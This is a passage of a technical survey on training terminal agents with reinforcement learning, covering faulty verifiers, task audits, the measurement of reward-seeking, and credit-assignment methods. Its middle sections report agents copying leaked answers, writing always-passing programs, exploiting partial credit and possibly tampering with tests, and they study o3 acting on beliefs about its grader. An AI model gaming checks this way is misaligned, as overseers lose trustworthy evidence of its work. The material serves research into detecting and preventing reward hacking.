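A language model judge can mistake apparent progress for real progress. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) tested this with agents that operate websites. It scored their attempts by visible actions such as clicks and edits, by a judge's estimate of how much of the task was complete, and by checks on the data stored behind the site. The checks on stored data predicted final success substantially better than the other two scores. The judge saw only what appeared on the screen, so the comparison reflects its limited view as well as its judgement.

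A judge that reads only the terminal transcript would have the same limitation and could easily have accepted the faulty first rotation script in the login-server task.

For work that does need a judge, the wording of the criteria matters. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026), a company's account of training a model for office work, illustrates this with six short board updates, three complete and three incomplete. A criterion that required a particular phrase and order rejected two of the complete updates. A criterion that required only a "useful forecast update" accepted all six. The criterion that worked named the decisions the board could take immediately and those that still needed a lawyer's approval.

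Paper Instruments also recommends separate criteria for separate achievements, so that an answer can earn credit for one without the other. The company reports that reinforcement learning with such rubrics raised its model's average score on six office-work benchmarks by 4.1 points. That gain comes from the whole training process, including new tasks, so it does not isolate the effect of the rubrics.

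A developer could use both kinds of reward to score the manager's explanation in the login-server task. Ordinary tests would check the address and the number of failed logins, and a judge would assess only whether the explanation was clear and whether its advice followed from the facts.

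## Faulty verifiers and reward hacking

The tests that determine an agent's reward can be wrong. An agent may then earn reward without doing the intended task, which is called reward hacking, or do the task correctly and earn nothing. Such faults are common. When two language models audited the June version of TMax, one found fault with 64% of its tasks and the other with 92%.

### Four kinds of fault

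A false positive is a reward for an attempt that did not complete the task. Yao and colleagues describe a task that asks for repaired configuration files and a script that generates a report from those files. The verifier checks the report but never runs the script, so an agent could write the report directly and pass.

A false negative is a correct attempt that earns no reward. One task gives a formula and requires the results to six decimal places. For one input the correct result is 0.664799, but the verifier checks for 0.664815, so an agent that followed the formula scored zero.

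A hidden requirement is a condition that the tests enforce but the instruction doesn't mention, and it leads to false negatives. In one text-processing task, an agent's Rust program produced the right output but received no reward because a test searched the source code for the name `is_alphabetic`. The agent had used `is_ascii_alphabetic`, which fits the instruction at least as well.

Leaked answers, which the agent can read in the instruction or the sandbox, lead to false positives. One task asked for the text of a news ticker in a video, but a file next to the video contained the correct text. The agent noticed the file and still tried the intended method first. Its result had a similarity of 0.37 to the correct text, and the task required 0.85, so the agent copied the file and received full reward. The training update would then reinforce the copying along with the honest work before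 it.

### How training spreads a rare shortcut

Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 1% of its attempts and always passes when it does, while its honest attempts pass 20% of the time. In an ordinary test run, the shortcut raises the average score by only 0.8 points, which nobody would notice. In training, the baseline is about 0.21, so a shortcut attempt has an advantage of +0.79, while honest attempts have an average advantage slightly below zero. The update therefore makes the model more likely to take the shortcut in the next batch.

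A simple model of this growth treats the shortcut and the honest approach as two options whose odds change with their average rewards:

$$\frac{q_{k+1}}{1-q_{k+1}}=e^{\eta(r_s-r_h)}\,\frac{q_k}{1-q_k}$$

Here *q<sub>k</sub>* is the share of attempts that use the shortcut at update *k*, *r<sub>s</sub>* and *r<sub>h</sub>* are the average rewards of shortcut and honest attempts, and *η* is the step size. With *η* = 0.05 and the rewards above, the shortcut accounts for 7% of attempts after 50 updates, half after about 115, and 99% after about 230. Real training is noisier, and most shortcuts work only on some tasks, but a habit such as looking for a file with the expected answer can carry over from one task to another. If 10.9% of tasks leak their answers, as one audit of TMax found, a batch of eight tasks contains nearly one leaky task on average.

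The growth rate depends on the gap between the shortcut's reward and the average reward for honest attempts, which is smaller for a more capable model. If honest attempts passed 90% of the time instead of 20%, the odds of the shortcut would grow at one-eighth of the rate.

False negatives often do less damage, because a group of attempts that all fail doesn't change the model. They do more when correct work fails and something else passes. Yao and colleagues found a task in which the agent had to replace a program that compares software versions. The original program was broken and reported success for every comparison the agent tried, and the verifier rewarded agreement with it. One agent noticed this, wrote a program that always reports success, and received full reward. A correct program would have disagreed with the broken one and failed.

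### Rising rewards and falling scores

A developer can easily miss such problems. When partial credit on TermiGen's tasks taught Yao and colleagues' agent to stop early, only the outside benchmarks showed the decline. Held-out tasks from the same generator aren't an independent check, because their verifiers are likely to have the same faults.

Faulty tests alone did not cause the decline, because the model with broader imitation training improved on the same tasks with the same reward. This fits the simple model above, since an agent with more skills can earn more by finishing a task. But the broader training set also had almost six times as many rollouts, so the difference could be due to variety, quantity or both.

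Yao and colleagues did control for quantity in a related experiment, by cutting the broad set to the size of the narrow one, about 13,600 rollouts. They then trained both models with reinforcement learning on filtered TMax tasks. The two models performed about equally before reinforcement learning, but the model trained on the broad set was well ahead afterwards. Variety therefore seems to matter independently of quantity, although this experiment measured general performance and not reward hacking.

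### What the audits found

For the first audit of TMax, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read each task's instruction, verifier and container definition without running anything. The model judged whether a competent agent that followed the instruction could understand the task and pass, and whether the verifier really checked the work. It then gave the task one of eight labels, such as "clean", "verifier too weak" or "answer leak". Ivison and colleagues later applied the same labels to their tasks with a newer judge, GPT-5.6 Sol.

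| Task set | Judge | Clean | Verifier too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMax, June version | GPT-5.4 | 35.8% | 40.4% |
| TMax, June version | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.7% | 76.4% |
| TermiGen | GPT-5.4 | 10.1% | 51.4% |
| TerminalTraj | GPT-5.4 | 3.3% | 67.2% |

The two judges assessed nearly the same TMax tasks, but one rated almost five times as many as clean. GPT-5.6 Sol may have found faults that the older model missed, or it may have applied a stricter standard. Many cases are open to interpretation. For example, one instruction asks for a C program that uses particular system functions. The verifier checks that a program with the right name is running and that its output is correct, but not how it works. The label "too weak" is fair, but many agents would write the C program anyway, so the share of weak verifiers measures how often agents could take a shortcut rather than how often they do.

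Yao and colleagues tested their judge, GPT-5.4, by having Claude Opus 4.8 label 120 TMax tasks, 15 from each of eight categories, without seeing how GPT-5.4 had labeled them. The two models chose the same category for only 22.5% of the tasks, partly because a task can have several faults and each model had to pick one. They agreed much more often on whether a task was faulty at all. Claude found a fault in 94 of the 105 tasks that GPT-5.4 had called faulty, but agreed with only 6 of GPT-5.4's 15 "clean" labels.

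If those rates held for the whole set, Claude would label about 21% of the June tasks clean, which is between the other two judges' figures. This estimate is rough because the sample of 15 is small and gave rare faults the same weight as common ones. A "faulty" label is therefore fairly reliable, but a "clean" one is not. All three judges are language models reading the same files, so they could also make the same mistakes.

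The training results offer some independent support. In Ivison and colleagues' comparison, Qwen 3.5 9B scored 15.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 after training on TerminalTraj, 21.2% after TermiGen and 27.3% after the unrepaired TMax tasks. The three sets rank in the same order by GPT-5.4's clean rates. Three sets are too few to establish a pattern, and they also differ in difficulty and variety.

Researchers now study weak verifiers directly. *Terminal Wrench*, a 2026 dataset that Yao and colleagues cite, contains 331 terminal environments in which agents can hack the reward.

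### Repairing and filtering tasks

GPT-5.6 Sol patched 10,990 of the 11,160 TMax tasks with weak verifiers and 1,018 of the 1,592 that leaked answers. To measure the effect, Ivison and colleagues trained the same model on the tasks before and after repair.

| Training tasks for Qwen 3.5 9B | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% ± 1.9 | 20.5% ± 1.7 |
| TMax before repair | 59.8% ± 1.8 | 27.3% ± 1.4 |
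| TMax after repair | 65.6% ± 2.0 | 29.6% ± 1.8 |

Repair improved results on Lite by 5.8 points, about twice the standard error. The 2.3-point gain on version 2.1 is about one standard error and could be due to chance. The repaired set also leaves out about 1,000 tasks, so dropping bad tasks may account for part of the improvement.

Ivison and colleagues think repair helped by making the model less likely to rely on shortcuts, but the benchmark scores don't show this directly. Repair may also have corrected false negatives. Gemini 3 Flash solved 49% of a sample of the repaired tasks in one attempt, compared with 42% of a sample of the June version. Stricter tests alone should have lowered the success rate. The difference could partly reflect which tasks were in the samples, but it suggests that repair made some tasks fairer.

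GPT-5.6 Sol both found the faults and wrote the repairs, so any kind of fault it tends to overlook would remain. A stricter test can also add a hidden requirement if the instruction stays the same.

Yao and colleagues discarded faulty tasks instead of repairing them. They removed every TMax task that GPT-5.4 had labelled faulty, then had the same model attempt the others twice and dropped those it failed both times, which left about 3,500 tasks. Failed attempts can reveal tests that reject correct work, but lenient tests make a task easier to pass, so only the labelling can identify them.

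They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 3,500 randomly chosen TMax tasks to see how much this mattered. Its average score on four benchmarks rose from 12.5 to 17.7, while their full recipe reached 19.4. Unfiltered tasks produced about three-quarters of the gain, even though most of them were probably faulty. Filtering may not account for all of the other 1.7 points, because the full recipe also penalised repetition.

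Yao and colleagues report a larger benefit for newer Qwen models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Compared with training on all the June tasks, training on the filtered tasks gave gains that were on average 106% larger on Terminal-Bench Lite and 30% larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1. These percentages can look large when the original gain was small, as it was for the 27-billion-parameter model. They also took the comparison scores from the TMax paper but ran their own training with different sandboxes.

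### Defences during a training run

Yang and colleagues relied mainly on an audit to protect T1's training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored tasks on eight weighted criteria, with the most weight on whether the instruction matched the verifier. It rejected a task outright if it found a hidden requirement, leaked tests, a shortcut to the solution or a verifier too weak to check the goal. In the main pass, it accepted 5,902 tasks, marked 3,251 as borderline and rejected 5,847. Yang and colleagues then repaired the instructions of 6,875 tasks and repeated the audit. Rewriting an instruction can fix a hidden requirement by stating it, but it cannot fix a weak verifier.

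An audit also cannot stop an agent from changing a good test. T1's verifiers ran in the same sandbox as the agent, and nothing checked for tampering during the run. Yang and colleagues list two simple protections as next steps. One is to mount the test files as read-only. The other is to record a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the file is edited, and compare it before grading.

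These measures protect the test files but not the other software that the tests use. Harbor can optionally run the verifier in a separate sandbox, which protects more, if the tests allow it. None of these measures helps if the test itself is weak. T1 improved on outside benchmarks, so tampering probably did not supply most of its reward, but that improvement doesn't rule out occasional tampering.

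Yang and colleagues also monitored the number of turns and the length of attempts during training. Such measurements can show that behaviour has changed, but not why. River's agent produced shorter output when it exploited partial credit, while some of T1's smaller models took more and more turns. A developer therefore has to look for unexplained increases or decreases, read some attempts, and regularly test the model on tasks from a different source.

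### Unrequested actions

A sound verifier can still reinforce unwanted behaviour because it checks only the conditions written into it. An agent can pass every test while doing something nobody asked for. The developers of ROME, an earlier terminal agent that Ivison and colleagues mention, reported unrequested actions during its training.

Such an incident shows that an agent can take these actions, but not that it was pursuing reward. Training can make an unrequested action more common just because it happened to occur in successful attempts. Determining whether a model acts on what it believes its grader will reward requires a controlled experiment.

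### Measuring reward-seeking

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment to measure reward-seeking. A model is reward-seeking, in the paper's terms, if it forms a picture of its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, because a model that has learned to skip difficult tests is hacking its reward but may do so from habit, without considering the grader. A reward-seeking model can also behave well, as long as it believes that good behaviour earns reward.

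The experiment changes a model's beliefs by training it on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers, that treat a false claim as true. The documents might say that graders prefer list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, to ordinary loops. If the model then writes more comprehensions, it may be seeking the grader's approval. But the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), explains that the model may instead have inferred that users like comprehensions and be writing them to serve users.

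Højmark and colleagues therefore set the grader's preferences against those of another authority, such as the user or the company's leadership. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and the leadership prefers loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. The grader gap is how often the first copy writes comprehensions minus how often the second does.

If the first copy used comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap near zero, and one that followed the leadership would have a negative gap.

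Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The grader gap tended to be larger in later versions. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the gap stayed comparatively flat and close to zero, so a general increase in obedience does not explain the rise.

They found a similar change in two tests of honesty. In one, the model has to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needs to complete the task. The documents said either that the grader rewards completion no matter what and the leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. These beliefs made little difference to an early version of o3 but a large difference to a late one.

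To check the measure, the team applied it to models with known tendencies. Training gpt-oss-120b to hack rewards raised its average grader gap from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed much less for a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned reward hacking less thoroughly. The measure therefore seems to detect a real difference between models. But the o3 result comes from a single training run, and the tests were not long terminal tasks.

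*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the increase seen in o3. Olmo 3 differs from o3 in many ways, including its training, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it shows that reinforcement learning does not always have this effect.

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning. They also warn that training against bad behaviour might change only what the model believes the grader rewards. Their experiments tested neither prediction.

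*Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to study when reward-seeking should emerge. It compares reasoning about reward with behaviours that earn reward without such reasoning. In the model, reward-seeking can outcompete these behaviours even if it is very rare at first, provided the training tasks are varied enough. This is probably because working out what the grader rewards helps on every task, while a habit learned for one kind of task helps only on that kind.

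Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general framework for calculating which training pressures make a trait more common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. If that is right, the variety that makes a task set like TMax useful would also make reward-seeking more likely. The o3 experiment doesn't test this, because its versions differed in amount of training, not in task variety.

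## Updating the model and assigning credit over long attempts

Even a sound verifier gives only one score per attempt, and in T1's longer rollouts the trainer applies that score to about 10,000 tokens. In the login-server task, the agent wrote a wrong report on turn 3 and a faulty script on turn 7, then fixed both and passed every test. A simple update makes both mistakes more likely, and correcting this would take many more attempts. Each attempt takes sandbox time, so developers want to learn as much as possible from it.

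The main tool for credit assignment is the baseline in the policy gradient, which trainers usually compute from other attempts at the same task or estimate with a critic.

### A baseline from other attempts

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) comes from DeepSeekMath, a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. The model makes *G* attempts at one task, and the trainer compares their rewards:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

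Every token the model generated in attempt *i* gets the same advantage *A<sub>i</sub>*. A group with equal rewards still provides no learning signal, because each reward equals the mean and so every advantage is zero.

With a pass-or-fail reward, the advantages depend only on the share of attempts that succeed.

| Successes in the group | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
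| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 1 of 32 | +5.57 | −0.18 |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes much more weight. A single success among 32 attempts counts 5.6 times as much as a success in an evenly split group. Ivison and colleagues subtract the mean without dividing, which reduces this ratio to 1.9.

Group size determines how often the model can learn from a hard task. If the model solves a task 5% of the time, a group of 8 attempts contains both successes and failures about 34% of the time, and a group of 32 does about 81% of the time.

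Larger groups don't raise the success rate, though. With a budget of 256 attempts, a trainer could run 32 groups of 8, of which about 11 would be mixed, or 8 groups of 32, of which about 6 would be mixed. About 13 attempts would succeed either way. The larger groups waste fewer attempts on uniform results and estimate the baseline more accurately, but they cover only a quarter as many tasks.

Ivison and colleagues compared these two arrangements in early experiments and found that training was less likely to collapse with groups of 32. Both arrangements used the same number of attempts per update, so a more accurate baseline could plausibly explain the difference, but they did not test this separately.

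### Limiting the size of an update

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) dates from 2017 and addresses a different problem as well. The trainer generates a batch of attempts with one version of the model and then changes the model, so the batch no longer reflects what the model would do. PPO measures this change for each token *x<sub>j</sub>* as a ratio of probabilities:

$$\rho_j(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(x_j\mid x_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(x_j\mid x_{<j})}$$

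It then minimises a clipped loss over the tokens the model generated:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\operatorname{mean}_j\Big[\min\big(\rho_j A_j,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_j,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_j\big)\Big]$$

Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the model generated it, and *ε* is 0.2, the value in T1's training. If the token's advantage is positive, the loss pushes its probability up until it passes 0.12, after which the token contributes no gradient. If the advantage is negative, the token stops contributing gradient once its probability falls below 0.08.

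The minimum matters when a token's probability has moved the wrong way. If the probability of a token with a positive advantage has dropped to 0.05, the loss still provides a gradient to raise it. The clip does not strictly limit how far a probability moves, because gradients from other tokens can push it further.

GRPO normally uses the same clipped loss, as in Shrivastava and colleagues' experiments. The main difference from PPO is where the advantage comes from.

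### Predicting the reward with a critic

PPO's baseline comes from a critic, a network that reads an attempt up to some point and predicts its final reward. The trainer fits the critic by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards the attempts received. Each task needs only one attempt, because the critic supplies the expected reward.

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) turns these predictions into advantages. With *s<sub>j</sub>* for the text before token *j* and *V*(*s<sub>j</sub>*) for the critic's prediction, the formulas are:

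$$\delta_j=r_j+\gamma V(s_{j+1})-V(s_j),\qquad A_j=\sum_{n\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^n\,\delta_{j+n}$$

The reward *r<sub>j</sub>* is zero until the last token, so *δ<sub>j</sub>* is normally just the change in the prediction after token *j*. The discount *γ* is 1 in T1. The setting *λ* controls how much later changes count. If *λ* is 0, the advantage is the immediate change alone. If *λ* is 1, all the intermediate predictions cancel and leave the final reward *R* minus the current prediction:

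$$A_j=\big(V(s_{j+1})-V(s_j)\big)+\big(V(s_{j+2})-V(s_{j+1})\big)+\dots+\big(R-V(s_{\text{last}})\big)=R-V(s_j)$$

The table applies this to the login-server attempt, with invented predictions and a pass-or-fail reward. It treats each turn as one step for simplicity. The group column assumes that one attempt in four succeeded and that the trainer only subtracts the mean.

| Turn | Prediction before | Prediction after | Advantage, group baseline | Advantage, *λ* = 1 | Advantage, *λ* = 0 |
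|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7: write the faulty script | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.75 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| 9: test with a failed login | 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.75 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| 10: make the server reopen its log | 0.7 | 0.9 | +0.75 | +0.3 | +0.2 |

Only *λ* = 0 penalises the faulty script in this attempt, and only because the critic's estimate of success falls from 0.6 to 0.4 after the script. Without that drop, there would be no penalty. With *λ* = 1, the script has a positive advantage because the attempt eventually succeeded. But if attempts with this script succeed 40% of the time, as the critic predicts, the script's average advantage with *λ* = 1 is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, the same as with *λ* = 0. A high *λ* therefore relies less on the critic's accuracy but needs more attempts to average out the noise.

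Yang and colleagues set *λ* to 1 for T1. They describe the critic as distributing credit over the attempt, but with this setting the critic separates good commands from bad ones only on average.

### Training T1

T1 is based on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which uses about 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters for each token. Yang and colleagues started reinforcement learning from a version fine-tuned on recorded rollouts. The critic was a second copy of the full network with a new output layer that produces a single number. The two networks took turns on the same processors.

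Yang and colleagues warmed up the critic on the TMax tasks by training it together with the policy, and kept only the critic. They then needed just two rounds of rollouts to recalibrate it for the main run's reward, the number of tests passed.

Each update in the main run used one attempt at each of 512 tasks and took about an hour. The trainer updated the critic first but computed the advantages from the predictions the critic had made before that update. The critic's learning rate was 1.5 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, 15 times the policy's rate of 1.0 × 10<sup>−6</sup>. The paper also gives a factor of 30, but that compares the critic's rate with a standard rate half the policy's. The critic can take larger steps because it only has to fit known rewards, whereas a large change to the policy could ruin the agent's behaviour.

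Yang and colleagues tested the model every ten updates.

| Updates | Score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 49.4% |
| 10 | 56.2% |
| 20 to 60 | 55.1% to 57.3% |
| 70 | 61.8% |
| 110 | 64.0% |

By update 110, the model had made about 56,000 attempts, or three to four for each of its 15,000 training tasks. Most of the improvement came on the benchmark's medium tasks, where the success rate rose from 58% to 78%. On hard tasks it rose only from 30% to 33%, and the model had solved every easy task before reinforcement learning.

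The average training reward rose from 0.25 to about 0.345 in the first 50 updates and then stayed nearly level, but the highest benchmark scores came later. Yang and colleagues think the agent was learning to pass different tests without passing more of them. That is possible, but random variation probably explains part of the late rise in benchmark scores.

They also credit the critic for the late gains, because its predictions were most accurate at that stage. They measure accuracy as explained variance:

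$$\mathrm{EV}=1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(R-V)}{\operatorname{Var}(R)}$$

A value of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than a constant. T1's critic settled between 0.71 and 0.86. In the earlier run without a warm-up, the critic started at −33.6, so subtracting its predictions added a lot of noise.

The evidence that the critic caused the late gains is weak. Nearly half of T1's improvement came in the first ten updates. In trial runs with 27-billion-parameter models, increasing the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times that of the policy raised the critic's explained variance from −39 to 0.11, but the agent's reward stayed flat. Yang and colleagues conclude from these runs that a better critic does not guarantee a better agent.

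High explained variance also doesn't necessarily mean that the critic can tell a good command from a bad one. The maximum reward for a T1 task depends on its number of tests, so a critic could predict much of the variation in reward just by guessing this number from the instruction. Checking for this would require several attempts at the same task.

### PPO or a group baseline

Before choosing PPO, Yang and colleagues ran GRPO with the same tasks, harness, reward and computing budget. The reward fluctuated without a clear trend, and the model scored 51.7% after both 10 and 20 updates. They argue that GRPO is poorly suited to long tasks.

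They argue in part that the attempts in a group often all get the same result on hard tasks. But their GRPO run used the number of tests passed as the reward, so a group could provide a signal even if no attempt finished the task. With a pass-or-fail reward, a trainer can discard groups with uniform results, as TMax's trainer does.

Groups also reduce the variety of tasks in each update. With 512 attempts per update, training with a critic can cover 512 tasks, while groups of 32 can cover only 16. This drawback is apparently not decisive, since Ivison and colleagues' smaller models improved with only eight tasks per update.

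The strongest objection to comparing attempts within a group is that the trainer must wait for the slowest one to end, and terminal attempts vary greatly in length. T1's trainer started 560 attempts, used the first 512 to finish and cancelled the rest. Cancelling the slowest attempts within a group would distort the comparison, since slow attempts may differ systematically from fast ones. Waiting is less of a problem in TMax, which has shorter attempts and keeps generating new ones while the model trains.

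The GRPO run adds little to these arguments because Yang and colleagues scored it only twice, at updates 10 and 20. From update 20 to 60, PPO scored between 55.1% and 57.3%, solving only three to five more tasks than GRPO. PPO's largest later gains came at updates 70 and 110, and nobody knows how GRPO would have scored by then. A useful comparison would run both methods for the same time, preferably with several random seeds.

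TMax shows that group baselines can work for terminal agents, but it does not show that ordinary GRPO would have worked for T1. Ivison and colleagues used DPPO, a variant of GRPO that was more stable in their pilot experiments, and their largest model barely improved. Shrivastava and colleagues used ordinary GRPO with groups of 16. This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on held-out tasks from 34.2% to 54.9% and a 14-billion-parameter model's from 35.3% to 60.3%, but their attempts had at most 16 turns.

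A critic probably becomes a better choice as attempts get longer, because the compute needed to repeat attempts grows faster than the compute needed for a second network. A group baseline is simpler and seems to work well enough for the short attempts in most open projects.

### Credit for individual commands

Groups of attempts can also provide information about single commands. In *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, Su and Wen introduce a method for this called Action Advantage Assignment (A³). Some earlier methods, such as GiGPO, compare actions taken from the same state in different attempts. This rarely works in a terminal, where almost every history is unique, so A³ looks for similar commands instead of identical states.

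Their program parses each command into a syntax tree, then turns the tree into a sequence that records the utilities and control structures but largely ignores specific file names and values. The distance between two commands is the number of edits needed to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. A distance of 0 means the commands have the same structure. For example, `grep -l "TODO" *.java` and `grep -l "FIXME" *.py` would be very close.

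A³ combines three comparisons. It compares the whole attempt with other attempts at the task, much as GRPO does. It also compares the attempt with others that ran similar commands at the same turn. Finally, it compares the average reward of attempts that chose one kind of command with the average of all attempts that had reached a similar point:

$$\delta=\operatorname{mean}(R\mid \text{similar history and command})-\operatorname{mean}(R\mid \text{similar history})$$

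Suppose four attempts at the login-server task have similar histories up to turn 5. Two then search the archives and two start on the rotation script. One of the two that search the archives succeeds, and the other three attempts fail.

| Command on turn 5 | Reward | Compared with attempts that ran a similar command | Compared with all attempts at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the archives | 1 | +1 | +0.25 |
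| Search the archives | 0 | −1 | +0.25 |
| Start the script | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Start the script | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

The last column gives credit for searching the archives even in the attempt that later failed. It estimates the same quantity as a critic with *λ* = 0 but uses averages over attempts instead of a second network. A³ then adds discounted differences from later turns. These averages are very noisy when a group contains few attempts, so the method then gives the last comparison less weight.

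Su and Wen trained Qwen3-14B on a mixture of shell and data tasks, including ShellOps, a task set they built. They used groups of four attempts, with at most six steps per attempt. On ShellOps tasks that require both a text answer and changes to files, A³ scored 21.9%, while the best of four other reinforcement learning methods scored 11.3%. When A³ compared only whole attempts, its score fell to 10.9%. Computing the advantages took about 0.02 seconds per update, so the extra comparisons added almost no time.

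The advantage did not carry over to ShellOps-Pro, a set of 150 harder tasks. With limits of six, eight and ten steps, A³ scored 22.9%, 25.9% and 25.3%, below GiGPO's 27.1%, 26.3% and 25.7%. A³ scored about 30% when the harness also selected relevant files for the prompt, but Su and Wen report no result for GiGPO with this help.

The benefit also varied with the maximum number of consecutive commands the method compares. On tasks with text answers, it scored 44.5% with a limit of three. With limits of one, two and five, it scored 34.7%, 29.8% and 36.2%, all below the 39.0% from comparing whole attempts alone. Either the method is sensitive to this setting or the scores are noisy.

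Similar commands can also have very different effects. `rm -r build` may remove files that the agent can easily recreate, while `rm -r src` may destroy the project. A method that assigns credit based mainly on a command's structure could give both the same amount.

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes the algorithm used to train ROME, Interaction-Perceptive Agentic Policy Optimization (IPA), which gives credit to chunks of interaction instead of individual tokens. In the login-server task, the test that exposed the fault, the repair and the second test could reasonably form one chunk, because the first test helped only when a repair followed. Crediting chunks is more precise than crediting a whole attempt, and it requires far fewer judgments than crediting each token. ROME's training also included further pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, so the finished model's scores alone cannot show how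 much IPA contributed.

### Learning from terminal output

Better credit assignment doesn't help when every attempt in a group fails and the rewards are all zero. At a 5% success rate, this happens in 44% of groups of 16 attempts. The failed attempts still contain error messages, file listings and other evidence of how the machine responds to commands.

Shrivastava and colleagues' method of also training the model to predict terminal output, called ECHO, uses this evidence. Its full loss is:

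$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ECHO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}+w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{env}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{env}}=-\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{j\in O'}\log p_\theta(x_j\mid x_{<j})$$

*O* is the set of all tokens the environment returned, and *O*′ contains only those that came from running commands. *O*′ leaves out the harness's warnings about badly formatted commands because the model memorised them within about 60 updates. A failed attempt contributes as much to the second loss as a successful one.

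Shrivastava and colleagues set the weight *w* to 0.05 and trained three models for 500 updates. One of them, OpenThinker-Agent-v1-SFT, is a version of Qwen3-8B that had already been trained to imitate expert rollouts. The table shows success rates after training with GRPO alone and with ECHO.

| Starting model | Held-out tasks | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9% → 63.7% | 9.5% → 11.4% | 2.7% → 5.2% |
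| OpenThinker-Agent-v1-SFT | 63.5% → 73.1% | 11.6% → 12.9% | 7.6% → 7.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.3% → 65.0% | 9.8% → 15.1% | 5.2% → 10.8% |

On held-out tasks, Qwen3-8B with ECHO did as well as the model trained first to imitate expert rollouts and then with GRPO. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, ECHO closed only half of the gap to that model. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that predicting output teaches a model how terminals behave, while expert rollouts also teach strategy, such as how to divide up a task and when to stop.

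They used 2,168 attempts by a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, to check whether the models had become better at predicting terminal output. The geometric mean probability that Qwen3-8B gave to the correct next token of output rose from about 0.75 to 0.93 on held-out tasks and from about 0.70 to 0.78 on Terminal-Bench Lite. GRPO alone hardly changed these figures.

However, better prediction doesn't always make a better agent, because an agent can predict exactly what a command will print without being able to tell whether the command is useful. The model with expert training also became much better at predicting output but barely improved on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

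In another experiment, Shrivastava and colleagues removed the reward and trained their best 8-billion-parameter model for up to 100 more updates on predicting terminal output alone. Its success rate rose by 10.0 points on tasks about writing Python scripts and by 5.2 points on a set of general terminal tasks, but fell by 3.9 points on Terminal-Bench Lite. The Python tasks may have improved most because Python errors often point directly to the faulty line. These three runs used only attempts in which every command had a valid format. The reported gains are the best among several checkpoints, so they are probably somewhat too high.

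These results suggest that terminal output is a useful extra training signal for weak models, which fail most of their attempts. It is unclear how much a stronger model would gain, since it already predicts ordinary output well and earns rewards more often.

### Giving the agent hints during training

Another way to avoid groups in which every attempt fails is to make the environment more helpful. In *Environments as Scaffold*, Yuan, Jin and Cao (2026) added two kinds of information to the environment's responses: action guidance, which suggests what to do next, and observation enrichment, which reveals more about the current state. In the login-server task, guidance might suggest looking for older logs, while an enriched response might show which file the server is writing to.

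In SciWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments, guidance helped most early in training and near the start of an attempt. Enriched observations helped more later, perhaps because an agent needs some skill to use them. The final method therefore gives guidance in steps 1 to 3 of an attempt for the first 100 updates, then enriches observations in steps 6 to 10 for the next 100. It adds the extra information only half the time, and all tests use the ordinary environment.

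Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on SciWorld and on BFCL, a benchmark for using software tools, with three group-based algorithms. The average score was higher with the richer environment in all six combinations, by 2.8 points on average. Neither benchmark involves long terminal tasks, so the size of the gain may be different on those tasks.

The help has to be the same for every attempt in a group. When it varied within groups, Yuan and colleagues saw the success rate rise and fall sharply. The GRPO formula may explain this, because if one attempt succeeds with a hint and the others fail without one, the update credits the successful attempt's commands for the hint's effect.

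Agents can also become too willing to follow suggestions. One of the smaller models fell from 41% to 34% on requests with missing information, where it should have asked for clarification instead of acting.

In another test, models trained with richer responses predicted such responses even in the ordinary environment. For example, they increasingly predicted that a command to change the current folder would also print the folder's full path. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned the extra information. But the ordinary environment does not print the path, so the models had also learned to predict its output incorrectly in this case.

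Hints help only if they make some attempts succeed. On AppWorld, a harder set of tasks that involve operating many apps, the same method never produced a positive reward. A terminal task far beyond the model would have the same problem, unless the verifier gives partial credit or the trainer also uses the terminal's output.

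## Keeping training stable: sandboxes, delays and mismatched probabilities

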